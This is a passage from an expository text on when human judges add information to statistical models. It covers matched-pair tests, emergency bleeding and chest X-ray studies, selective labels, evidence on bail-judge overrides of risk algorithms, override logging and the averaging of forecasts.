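In the artificial example, R_e² is .50 and C is about .29, so the gain is about 4 percent of the outcome's variance. The formula includes neither the judge's weights nor the judge's consistency, so a judge with bad weights can still be useful. Inconsistency matters indirectly, because noise in the judge's remainder lowers C.

In Goldberg's data, C was .08 for the typical clinician and .13 for the average of all 29. Adding one typical clinician to the regression would therefore raise the correlation with the diagnoses from .46 to about .465. Adding the average of all 29 would raise it to about .474, a gain too small for most clinics to justify paying 29 psychologists. Both estimates are the author's approximate calculations from rounded figures, and they describe the fit to the same patients, not to new ones.

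Small gains are also hard to detect. C is a partial correlation, and a study needs about 8/C² cases to have an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual 5 percent significance level. A study needs about 1,250 cases if C is .08 and 470 if it is .13. Even if C is .17, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, it needs about 280, so an employer who tries the test on 60 past hires and finds nothing has learnt very little.

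When adding the judge's prediction improves a linear regression, the judge may know something that was not recorded, or the gain may come from a curved relationship or an interaction among the recorded variables, as it did with Ganzach's scatter. Starting from a more flexible model reduces this ambiguity, but a sceptic can always suggest that a still better model would have found the pattern.

### Swapping predictions between identical cases

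Alur and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by comparing cases that have the same recorded values. If two patients have identical records, every model must give them the same prediction, however sophisticated it is. A physician who can tell which of them is in danger must be using something outside those records. Their procedure, ExpertTest, works as follows:

1. Find the two cases that are most alike on the recorded variables and set them aside as a pair. Repeat with the remaining cases until there are L pairs.
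2. Calculate the judge's total loss on these cases, such as the number of wrong predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the judge's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. Then calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how often the shuffled predictions did at least as well as the real ones, settling ties by a coin toss. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

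If the judge uses only the recorded variables, plus noise, then two patients with identical recorded variables were equally likely to receive either of their two predictions. Swapping those predictions should increase the loss about as often as it reduces it. If the real predictions have a lower loss than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the judge probably has other information. The test requires no model of the outcome or of the judge.

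Alur and colleagues tried the test on the artificial example, using 100 pairs from each simulated sample of 1,000 cases. The test detected the judge's use of U in 94 percent of the samples. When they also matched the pairs on U, so that the judge had no extra information, it gave a false alarm in 3 percent of the samples.

The two cases in each pair must be very similar, however. Suppose the first patient in a pair has slightly worse blood values than the second. She is more likely to have a bad outcome and also more likely to worry the physician, so swapping the predictions will usually make them less accurate, even if the physician has seen only the blood values. In a simulation with 500 cases and three variables, the judge knew nothing extra, but the test wrongly detected extra knowledge every time when all the cases were paired. Using only the closest pairs lowers this risk, but it leaves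 fewer pairs, which makes real knowledge harder to detect.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency physicians have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard aid to this decision, combines nine facts about the patient, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

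The researchers treated an admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which they defined as a procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days after being sent home. About 42 percent of the patients had such an outcome. Sensitivity in the table is the share of these patients whom the physician or rule admitted, and specificity is the share of the other patients sent home.

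| Decision | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | .55 | .99 | .24 |
| Admit if the score exceeds 0 | 88% | .53 | .99 | .19 |
| Admit if the score exceeds 1 | 80% | .60 | .98 | .33 |
| Admit if the score exceeds 7 | 40% | .79 | .73 | .84 |

The rule "admit if the score exceeds 1" was more accurate than the physicians, at .60 against .55. But the physicians were more cautious, and a needless admission lowers accuracy as much as a missed emergency does. Compared with the rule that matched their sensitivity of .99, the physicians sent home slightly more of the patients who did not need a bed. On these figures, neither the score nor the physicians' judgement is clearly better.

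The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision. The published p-value is below .001, about the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can give. The chance of getting at least 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin is about one in 18 billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

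Only 4.4 percent of the pairs are informative, so the effect on accuracy is small. Each harmful swap creates two errors, a needless admission and a wrongful discharge, and a random shuffle would make half of the possible swaps. Shuffling would therefore add about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients. By the author's calculation, the physicians' extra information was worth about two percentage points of accuracy.

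If the outcomes are sound, the result shows that no algorithm trained on these nine inputs alone could replace everything the physicians knew. Their extra information may still have been in the hospital's records. For example, the score reduces haemoglobin to a few steps, while a physician sees the exact value. When the researchers matched patients on the exact measurements, 36 swaps made the decisions worse and 6 made them better. The physicians still seemed to know something more, but the evidence is less clear because no two patients were now identical.

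The physicians may also have asked about blood thinners, which can make bleeding more severe and are not part of the score. Alur and colleagues offer this only as an example of what a physician might learn by talking to a patient. The hospital could look for the actual explanation in the files of the 42 pairs. If blood thinners explain most of the pairs, the hospital can add a question about them to the form, match patients on the answer and run the test again.

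### Groups the model cannot tell apart

Exact matching soon leaves too few cases to compare. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) later analysed the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* and found that 2,893 of them fell into 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups contained only a handful of patients, too few to show which patients would benefit from a physician's opinion.

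Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with cases that a chosen class of models cannot usefully distinguish. The class might be all short decision trees, or every model a hospital is able to run. Let Y be the outcome, J the judge's prediction and f(X) the prediction of a model f, all between 0 and 1. A group of cases is α-indistinguishable if, for every model in the class,

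|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

The method divides all cases into groups. When α is small, none of the models can separate high outcomes from low ones very well within a group. The method then fits a separate regression of the outcome on the judge's prediction in each group. Where the judge has nothing to add, her prediction gets a weight of about zero.

The proof that this works is short. Within a group, a model's mean squared error is at least Var(Y) − 2Cov(f(X), Y), and therefore at least Var(Y) − 2α. The regression on the judge's prediction has an error of Var(Y) − Cov(Y, J)²/Var(J). Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above ¼, so this is at most Var(Y) − 4Cov(Y, J)². Putting the two together gives

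judge's error + 4Cov(Y, J)² ≤ model's error + 2α

where "judge's error" means the error of the regression that uses her prediction. If her predictions track the outcome closely enough within a group, the regression beats every model in the class there. The guarantee assumes that the groups really are indistinguishable and that there are enough cases to estimate the regressions.

Alur and colleagues first tried the method on chest X-rays, with eight image-recognition models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 X-rays. The majority opinion of five radiologists counted as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were compared with the models. Over all 500 X-rays, there was no clear difference in performance between the radiologists and the models. But all eight models gave a positive answer for the same 148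 patients, so their answers did not distinguish between these patients. Within this group, the three radiologists' answers did correlate with the correct ones.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage was in recognising patterns, which a better model might learn to do. The models' yes-or-no answers may also leave out some of what they had learnt. A neural network usually calculates a probability first, and these probabilities might have ranked the 148 patients. Five radiologists supplied the correct answers, and the three who competed against the models may share their habits.

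In a second study, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was 72.2 percent accurate, while the most accurate of four sets of participants reached 67.3 percent. But among photographs that the model scored similarly, people's guesses still predicted success. The participants saw the whole photograph, whereas the model had only the 33 features.

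For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used the class of decision trees with at most three levels of questions, which reduced the 669 groups to seven. The physicians' decisions remained informative within these groups, but using them lowered the mean squared error on 724 new patients only from .1442 to .1362. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the researchers conclude that the improvement is not significant. Both figures come from the same patients, so comparing the errors patient by patient would be more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. Physicians can thus have information that a test easily detects in matched pairs but that hardly improves predictions for patients as a whole.

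### What the knowledge is worth to a decision

A judge's prediction is useful in practice only if it could change which action is best. Decision theorists measure this usefulness by the value of information, which is the expected payoff of the best decision made with the prediction minus that of the best decision made without it.

The 148 X-rays show how much this can matter. The published percentages fit 106 patients with atelectasis and 42 without, from which one can work out the errors in the group:

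| | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| First radiologist | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Second radiologist | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| Third radiologist | 7 | 34 | 41 |

The first radiologist's answers contain information. Of the patients she called positive, 79 percent had a collapsed lung, compared with 49 percent of those she called negative. But a patient with a 49 percent chance of a collapsed lung probably still needs attention. If a missed case is more than about 1.14 times as bad as a false alarm, treating all 148 patients as positive is better than following any one of the three radiologists. Their answers then have no value for this decision, although they would for another, such as which patients to examine first.

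For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues compared policies that, for each of seven groups, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the physicians. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 such policies. One of them automates 86 percent of decisions and leaves to the physicians only the group where their judgement seemed to add most. Its sensitivity is 97.4 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for the physicians, and it admits 53.6 percent of the patients who do not need admission, compared with 77.0 percent. Among the 724 test patients, that would mean about 100 fewer needless admissions and about 7 more patients wrongly sent home.

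The policy is therefore an improvement only if missing a patient is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission. It also falls short of the 99 percent sensitivity that guidelines require. The researchers compared all the policies on the same 724 patients, so the best results are probably partly due to chance.

### How past decisions distort the test

All these tests compare a judge's predictions with outcomes, but the judge's own decisions may determine which outcomes anyone observes. This is the selective labels problem. If a court judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

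Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Thirty of them behave in court in a way that alarms the court judge, and 60 percent of these would fail to return if released. Of the other 70, 20 percent would fail to return. The court judge detains the 30 and releases the 70, so the outcome data contain 14 failures among 70 people. A model trained on these data predicts a 20 percent risk for anyone with this record, although the true figure for all 100 is 32 percent. The court judge's use of what he or she saw therefore makes relying on the model look safer than it is. ExpertTest cannot detect that the court judge knew something extra, because everyone with a known outcome received the same decision.

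Filling in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record also assumes that the court judge knew nothing beyond the record, which is what the test is meant to check. Outcomes from more lenient court judges can help if courts assign cases at random, because lenient judges release some defendants whom a stricter colleague would have detained.

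A decision can also change the outcome. Liu and colleagues contrast deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain, with deciding whether to prescribe a drug. If a physician correctly sees that a patient is in danger and treats him successfully, the patient survives and the physician's concern looks like a false alarm. Good judgement may then produce a C of zero or less.

The bleeding study may have the opposite problem. It counts a procedure to stop the bleeding as an adverse outcome, and only patients in hospital can have that procedure. Two patients might have the same bleeding, which would stop by itself in both. The physician sends one home, and that patient recovers. She admits the other, and a specialist decides to treat the bleeding. The records then show that she admitted the patient with the adverse outcome and sent home the one without, even if she chose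 by tossing a coin.

Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and that they could observe whether discharged patients came back. This only reduces the problem, because the specialist mostly chooses among patients whom the emergency physician admitted, and the researchers could not see patients who returned to a hospital outside the system. The 42 pairs are therefore strong evidence that decisions are linked to recorded outcomes, but weaker evidence that the physicians foresaw those outcomes.

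Useful knowledge can concern something other than risk, such as whom a service would help. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that required unemployed people to attend re-employment services if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. The predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A caseworker who knew whom the services would help could therefore have been valuable even if she predicted the length of claims badly. To test for this knowledge, the programme would have to offer the services to some people at random and check whether those the caseworker had expected to benefit gained more than the others.

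### Where judges can acquire such knowledge

These tests require many cases, so it helps to know where a judge is likely to know something the model does not. Kahneman and Klein (2009), one a researcher of experts' biases and the other of their skill, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that judging the likely quality of an intuition requires asking how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists, but only under conditions that can be specified.

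The psychologist at the suicide prevention centre has little opportunity to learn, because she seldom finds out what a caller did. An emergency physician has more opportunity, because she sees many bleeding patients and can often learn within days what the specialists found. But her feedback is selective too, since she may never hear about a patient who went home and was fine, or who went to another hospital. A court judge never learns whether the people he detained would have returned to court. Past decisions therefore limit both what judges can learn from experience and what researchers can test.

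Models also work well in predictable environments with prompt feedback, provided that someone records the variables. Learnt intuition is therefore most likely to improve on a model when the judge meets people or sees things that the records describe poorly, and later learns the outcome. Judges may also know facts that they can use without trained intuition. A receptionist who knows that a patient has just moved abroad can predict that he will miss his next appointment, even if she has never seen such a case. Before collecting a thousand cases for a test, an organisation can ask its judges what they see that is not on the form and how often they learn the outcome of a case.

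## Letting the judge overrule the model

In 1954 Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses a professor's habits to predict that he will almost certainly go to the cinema one evening. But the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should predict that he will stay at home, however good the formula's record is. Psychologists now use the term "broken-leg case" for any case with a rare, decisive fact that the model lacks.

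Adding a variable for broken legs to the model would hardly help, because few professors break a leg in a given year, and a flooded road or a sick child would keep this professor at home just as surely. People often recognise such facts when they see them, even though nobody can list them all in advance.

In a 1957 article, Meehl asked when psychologists should use their heads instead of the formula. He pointed out that they usually have to, because no formula exists. When there is a formula and the psychologist disagrees with it, Meehl thought the psychologist should very seldom overrule it unless the situation is as clear as a broken leg.

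A broken leg is an unusually clear reason to overrule the formula. Anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and nobody needs a theory to see how it affects a trip to the cinema. A therapist who overrules the formula and predicts a relapse because of a patient's dream has to be right about both what the dream means and how that affects relapse. The therapist may still feel as certain as the professor's doctor.

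### When an override pays

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the model corrects an error if the model was wrong and creates one if it was right. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, overrides therefore help only when the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A judge who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve on its decisions if she can identify cases where it is usually wrong.

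Suppose a model is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. Twenty of these cases contain a decisive fact that nobody recorded, and the model is wrong in all twenty. The judge notices the fact in 15 of them and correctly overrides the model. She also mistakenly thinks she sees a decisive fact in some of the other 980 cases.

The model is right in 700 of those 980 cases and wrong in 280. If she overrode all of them, she would spoil 700 correct answers and accidentally correct 280 wrong ones, a net loss of 420. A mistaken override that falls on one of these cases at random therefore loses, on average, 420/980, or about .43, of a correct answer, and 35 of them cancel her gain of 15. By then she has made 50 overrides, of which 25 corrected an error (15 through insight and 10 through luck) and 25 created one.

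Thirty-five mistakes may sound like a generous allowance, but they are only 3.6 percent of the ordinary cases. A judge who correctly treats 95 percent of ordinary cases as ordinary will still override 49 of them. She will end up with about six more errors than the model would have made alone, although she caught three quarters of the broken legs. A more accurate model leaves even less room for mistakes:

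| Model's accuracy | Mistaken overrides that cancel 15 good ones | Share of the 980 ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 3.6% |
| 80% | 24 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 18 | 1.8% |

Mistaken overrides do less harm in cases where the model gives nearly even odds. If the model has a 55 percent chance of being right in each case, a mistaken override reduces the number of correct answers by only .10 on average, and the judge could make 150 of them before losing her gain. An organisation that knows the model's probabilities can therefore allow judges more freedom near the threshold than at the extremes.

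The rule changes when one error is worse than the other. Let a missed case be k times as bad as a false alarm, and let q be the share of the overridden cases in which the outcome occurs. Changing the model's "no" to "yes" gains k in those cases and loses 1 in the rest, so it pays if

q > 1/(1 + k)

Changing "yes" to "no" helps if q is below the same value. With k = 4, a judge who raises an alarm when the model has not helps if the model is wrong in more than one fifth of the cases she picks. If she cancels the model's alarms instead, she helps only if the model is wrong in more than four fifths of the cases she picks.

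The harm of a missed case gives cautious judges less reason to overrule the model than it seems to. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should already return "yes" for anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. A judge who keeps overriding "no" because a missed case would be terrible is lowering the threshold one case at a time, and probably by a different amount each time. It is better to lower the model's threshold for everyone.

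When a model predicts a quantity, an adjustment reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the model's error. If the model forecasts sales of 100 and the shop sells 120, raising the forecast to anything below 140 reduces the error, while lowering it increases it.

### Court judges and bail

Some of the best field evidence comes from bail decisions in the United States, where a court judge must release a defendant before trial or hold him in jail. In the places researchers have studied, the law allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a crime, which is also what the algorithms predict.

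In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared the decisions of New York court judges, who had no algorithm, with those of boosted trees trained on the recorded variables. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, describes the results. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not mainly the riskiest. In simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced crime, which here mostly meant failure to appear, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime.

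The court judges were most likely to make the mistake of releasing a high-risk defendant when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model fitted to their own past decisions would have reduced crime more than they did, so inconsistency was also part of the problem. But the judges were deciding without a model, so their results don't show whether someone who sees a model's output can tell when to reject it.

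*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied actual overrides. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 court judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

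A court judge may agree with the algorithm about who is risky but override it because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 percent of her defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 percent with the lowest scores. For each person she detains whom the algorithm would release, she therefore releases one it would detain. She does better than the algorithm only if the people she detains in this way are riskier than those she releases in their place.

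Because of selective labels, the researchers had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each score cut-off, the researchers related defendants' misconduct rate under each judge to the share that judge released, then extrapolated to a release rate of 100 percent.

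At the same release rates, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. By a rough calculation, 750 more people missed a court date or were rearrested than under the algorithm. About 90 percent of the court judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

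The successful court judges resembled the others in experience, politics and demographic background, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded variables. Angelova and colleagues therefore fitted a model to each group's decisions, using only the variables in the algorithm. The successful group did better than the model of its decisions, while the other group did worse than its own model. The successful court judges' departures from their usual rule thus contained information about the outcome, which corresponds to a positive C in the lens model equation.

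The court judges gained this information mostly from the written report and rarely from watching the defendant. They usually decided before the hearing, which was by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges, and an officer's notes on aggravating factors like a threat to a witness. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors, which predict a good deal. In a survey, they also placed far more importance on demographic facts such as race, while the successful judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

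The study is strong evidence that most of these overrides did harm, and the results were similar under several definitions of misconduct. It is less useful for deciding which court judges to trust, because the individual estimates are too imprecise to show reliably which of the 62 belong to the successful tenth.

A weaker tool can reverse the result. Ben-Michael and others analysed the first randomised trial of a risk tool in court, in which judges received the tool's assessment for some defendants but not others. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, following the tool led to more misclassifications than the decisions of unaided judges, because its recommendations on cash bail were needlessly harsh. Overriding such a tool is much more likely to help.

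Court judges who received the assessment followed it 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably large, at 1,891 cases, and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. But the main outcomes occurred in close to 30 percent of cases, so if the two groups were about equal in size, the trial could easily have missed a difference of up to four percentage points. That is more than the average harm from overrides in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

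### Hiring, medicine, child protection and sales

Hiring managers have shown a similar pattern. In 2018 the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that used a test to hire low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The economists counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant although a green one was available. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than workers hired without it, but managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. If managers making exceptions had mostly known something useful that the test missed, those who made more of them should have had better hires. But length of stay is only one part of a good hire, and a manager may sometimes accept a shorter stay for better work.

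In medicine, the evidence on departures from guidelines is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment did not justify most departures, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and others found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. They may know when a guideline does not apply, or they may just trust themselves more.

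Child protection workers have rejected a model's output for good reason. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. A tool showed them a risk score based on county records. A software fault sometimes made the displayed score wrong, and the researchers later worked out the correct scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look at the family's records.

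Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in Colorado in which teams of child protection workers saw a risk score for some reports but not for others. Showing teams the score reduced children's hospital visits for injuries, although the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The trial shows that a tool can be useful to people who are free to disagree with it, but it does not isolate the effect of the overrides, because it compared decisions made with the score to decisions made without it.

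The largest body of evidence on numerical adjustments comes from sales forecasting. In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software produced each initial forecast, and planners could raise or lower it. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic.

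A planner who changes a forecast by 40 percent usually has a reason, such as a promotion or the loss of a large customer, while a 3 percent change may only be tidying up a number that looks wrong. A small adjustment also takes time to make and can reduce the error by no more than its own size.

When discretion helped, people generally had specific, relevant information that the model didn't use. The hotline workers had the caller's account, the planners often knew about a coming event, and the successful court judges seem to have picked out the relevant facts in the report. Having the information isn't enough, though, because the less successful judges read the same reports.

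### Why people overrule too often

In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians could change a formula's conclusions. They found that the clinicians saw too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumbered their good ones. One reason is that false exceptions easily outnumber real ones when real ones are rare, as the earlier example shows. Another is that every case has some unusual feature for a judge to notice.

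Another reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people could tie a bonus to a model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistakes. This leads to bad choices whenever outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best available model then makes many visible errors.

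Many judges also overestimate their own insight. Yu and Kuncel quote Silzer and Jeanneret's claims that hiring assessors can see larger patterns in a candidate's behaviour and work out how relevant it is to later performance, but reply that there is little evidence for this. An assessor who believes these claims will still find a reason to override the model in almost any file.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to a model's verdicts about lying. Its 373 online participants each judged ten written statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, half of them false. Each statement came with a verdict from a supposed AI system, on a scale from −50 for a confident "lie" to 50 for a confident "true". The researchers had invented the verdicts, making them 89 percent accurate for some participants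 and 54 percent accurate for others, and they told each group its figure.

The more accurate system had an AUC of .90, but the participants who saw its verdicts had an AUC of only .76. The less accurate system had an AUC of .54, and the participants who saw its verdicts had an AUC of .57, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People could therefore tell roughly how much to trust the system, but their own judgement did not clearly improve on its accuracy in either group.

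People resisted accusations most. On average, they moved "lie" verdicts 19 points towards "true", but "true" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie". They moved accusations further when the system's confidence was higher. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because anyone who prefers answers near the middle will differ most from extreme verdicts. But the size of their departures from "true" verdicts did not grow with the system's confidence, so the scale cannot explain the whole pattern. Loconte and colleagues point out that people normally assume honesty and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences.

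Participants who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies also departed further from it, with a correlation of .34. Because they saw only a short text and could not question its author, the experiment shows more about people's willingness to overrule a good model than about what an investigator with other evidence could add. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which people changed the verdicts of a model with 69 percent accuracy and reduced the accuracy to chance.

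A vivid case can lead a judge to overrule the model in unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, the less successful court judges became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. The change had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate among the defendants they released.

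Fear of blame has similar effects. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that court judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which court judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing how much blame a court judge risks, because one who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

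Experience does not easily correct these habits. A court judge gets no feedback when she detains someone by mistake, but if she releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation and he commits a violent crime, the mistake becomes public. She may therefore learn to make harsh overrides whether or not they are accurate.

### Keeping a record of overrides

An organisation that allows overrides can find out whether they help, but only if it collects the evidence from the start. A workable procedure is as follows:

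1. Before overriding, the judge writes down the fact that the model lacks and how she knows it.
2. The organisation limits the number or size of the overrides.
3. A log records the model's prediction, the judge's prediction and the final decision for every case, including those without an override.
4. Once the outcomes are known, someone scores both sets of predictions.
5. An analyst tests reasons that keep recurring, and adds the valid ones to the model.

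The stated reason should be something another person could check, such as "He has moved abroad." A bad feeling about him doesn't qualify, though it may be worth recording as a rating. The form should also separate facts from goals. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that court judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice partly according to the offender's age, employment and marital status. The judges may have been pursuing mercy or fairness instead of predicting crime, and scoring such decisions as predictions would be unfair. The organisation should still know about them, because they may reveal a dispute over policy. The same judges gave Black offenders longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, a pattern the organisation could also detect from a log.

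A limit on overrides makes the judge choose her strongest cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, a judge who makes 15 good overrides and 5 mistaken ones gains about 13 correct answers, but one who overrides 18 percent of cases, as the bail court judges did, loses about 56. The limit should allow for unusual periods, since a flood can produce more broken-leg cases in a week than a normal year does. One solution is to agree beforehand that overrides based on a few specific facts, such as a confirmed death or a change of address, never count towards the limit.

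In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even by only a few points, and made better forecasts as a result. But in Bennett Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, people who could adjust the model's scores only within limits still removed its advantage. Even a small change can reverse a yes-or-no decision if it pushes a case across the threshold, so these decisions probably need a limit on how many cases people can change. For sales forecasts, the findings of Fildes and colleagues suggest a minimum size for changes instead, so planners could leave the forecast alone unless they have a reason to change it by, say, 10 percent.

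Yes-or-no overrides are easy to score when all the outcomes are known, because each one either corrected an error or created one. If overrides were as likely to hurt as to help, at least 33 of 50 would still turn out helpful about 1.6 percent of the time. An organisation should therefore expect to need several dozen overrides from a judge, with a clear majority of them helpful, before concluding that the judge is helping. Pooling the judges gives an answer sooner, but the average can hide a minority whose overrides help. If some errors do more harm than others, each override should count according to the harm it prevented or caused.

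Selective labels complicate the scoring when, for example, a loan officer refuses applicants whom the model approved. Where the stakes permit, the lender can grant a small random share of these loans anyway and see how many borrowers default. If they default no more often than other borrowers with the same score, the loan officer's reasons add nothing. Such an experiment would be hard to justify when a mistake could kill someone, so in those cases the organisation has to rely on indirect estimates like those from the bail study.

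The log also has to include cases where a reason to override the model was present but nobody did. People remember the patients on blood thinners who bled badly and forget those who went home and recovered. An analyst who sees only the overrides cannot tell how often the reason is a good one. The other cases are easier to record if, once a possibly relevant fact has come up a few times, the form asks about it in every case. The officer's notes in the bail reports already list such facts, and the aggravating factors appear in about 10 percent of cases, often enough to test as variables.

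A rare fact may never occur often enough for a statistician to estimate its weight, but if it nearly decides the outcome, a few cases are enough to show that. If the model were wrong in only half of the cases with a certain fact, the chance of it being wrong in ten out of ten would be less than one in a thousand. After ten failures in a row, provided no successes were left out of the log, the organisation can safely add a rule that sets the prediction whenever the fact is present. The judges then need to know that the model accounts for the fact, because otherwise they may keep overriding the model for the same reason and count the fact twice.

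## Combining the judge's prediction with the model's

An override replaces the model's prediction with the judge's. When the outcome is a quantity, such as next month's sales, an organisation can instead combine the two predictions, for example by averaging them. The average can be more accurate than either one, even if the judge is clearly the worse predictor.

### Why a worse predictor can help

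Suppose a shop will sell 110 coats. The model predicts 100, which is 10 too low, and the buyer predicts 130, which is 20 too high. Their average is 115, which is only 5 too high, because the errors partly cancel. If the buyer had instead predicted 90, the average would have been 95, which is further from 110 than the model's prediction. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how often the two err in the same direction.

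Suppose that both predictions are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let σ_M and σ_J be the standard deviations of the model's and the judge's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. The error variance of the simple average is

(σ_M² + σ_J² + 2ρσ_Mσ_J) / 4

If the judge's prediction gets a weight of w and the model's gets 1 − w, the error variance is smallest when

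w = (σ_M² − ρσ_Mσ_J) / (σ_M² + σ_J² − 2ρσ_Mσ_J)

The table applies these formulas to a model with a typical error of 10 and a judge with a typical error of 14.

| Correlation of errors | Error of the simple average | Best weight on the judge | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | .34 | 8.1 |
| .3 | 9.7 | .27 | 9.2 |
| .6 | 10.8 | .125 | 9.9 |
| .71 | 11.1 | 0 | 10.0 |

At a correlation of .3, the simple average is slightly better than the model alone. At .6 it is worse, although a small weight on the judge still helps a little. The best weight on the judge falls to zero when the correlation reaches 10/14, or about .71. Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, which means moving the prediction away from the judge's. This can be right in principle, because a judge who makes the same mistakes as the model, but larger, shows where the model is wrong. Few organisations,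 however, know the correlation well enough to use a negative weight.

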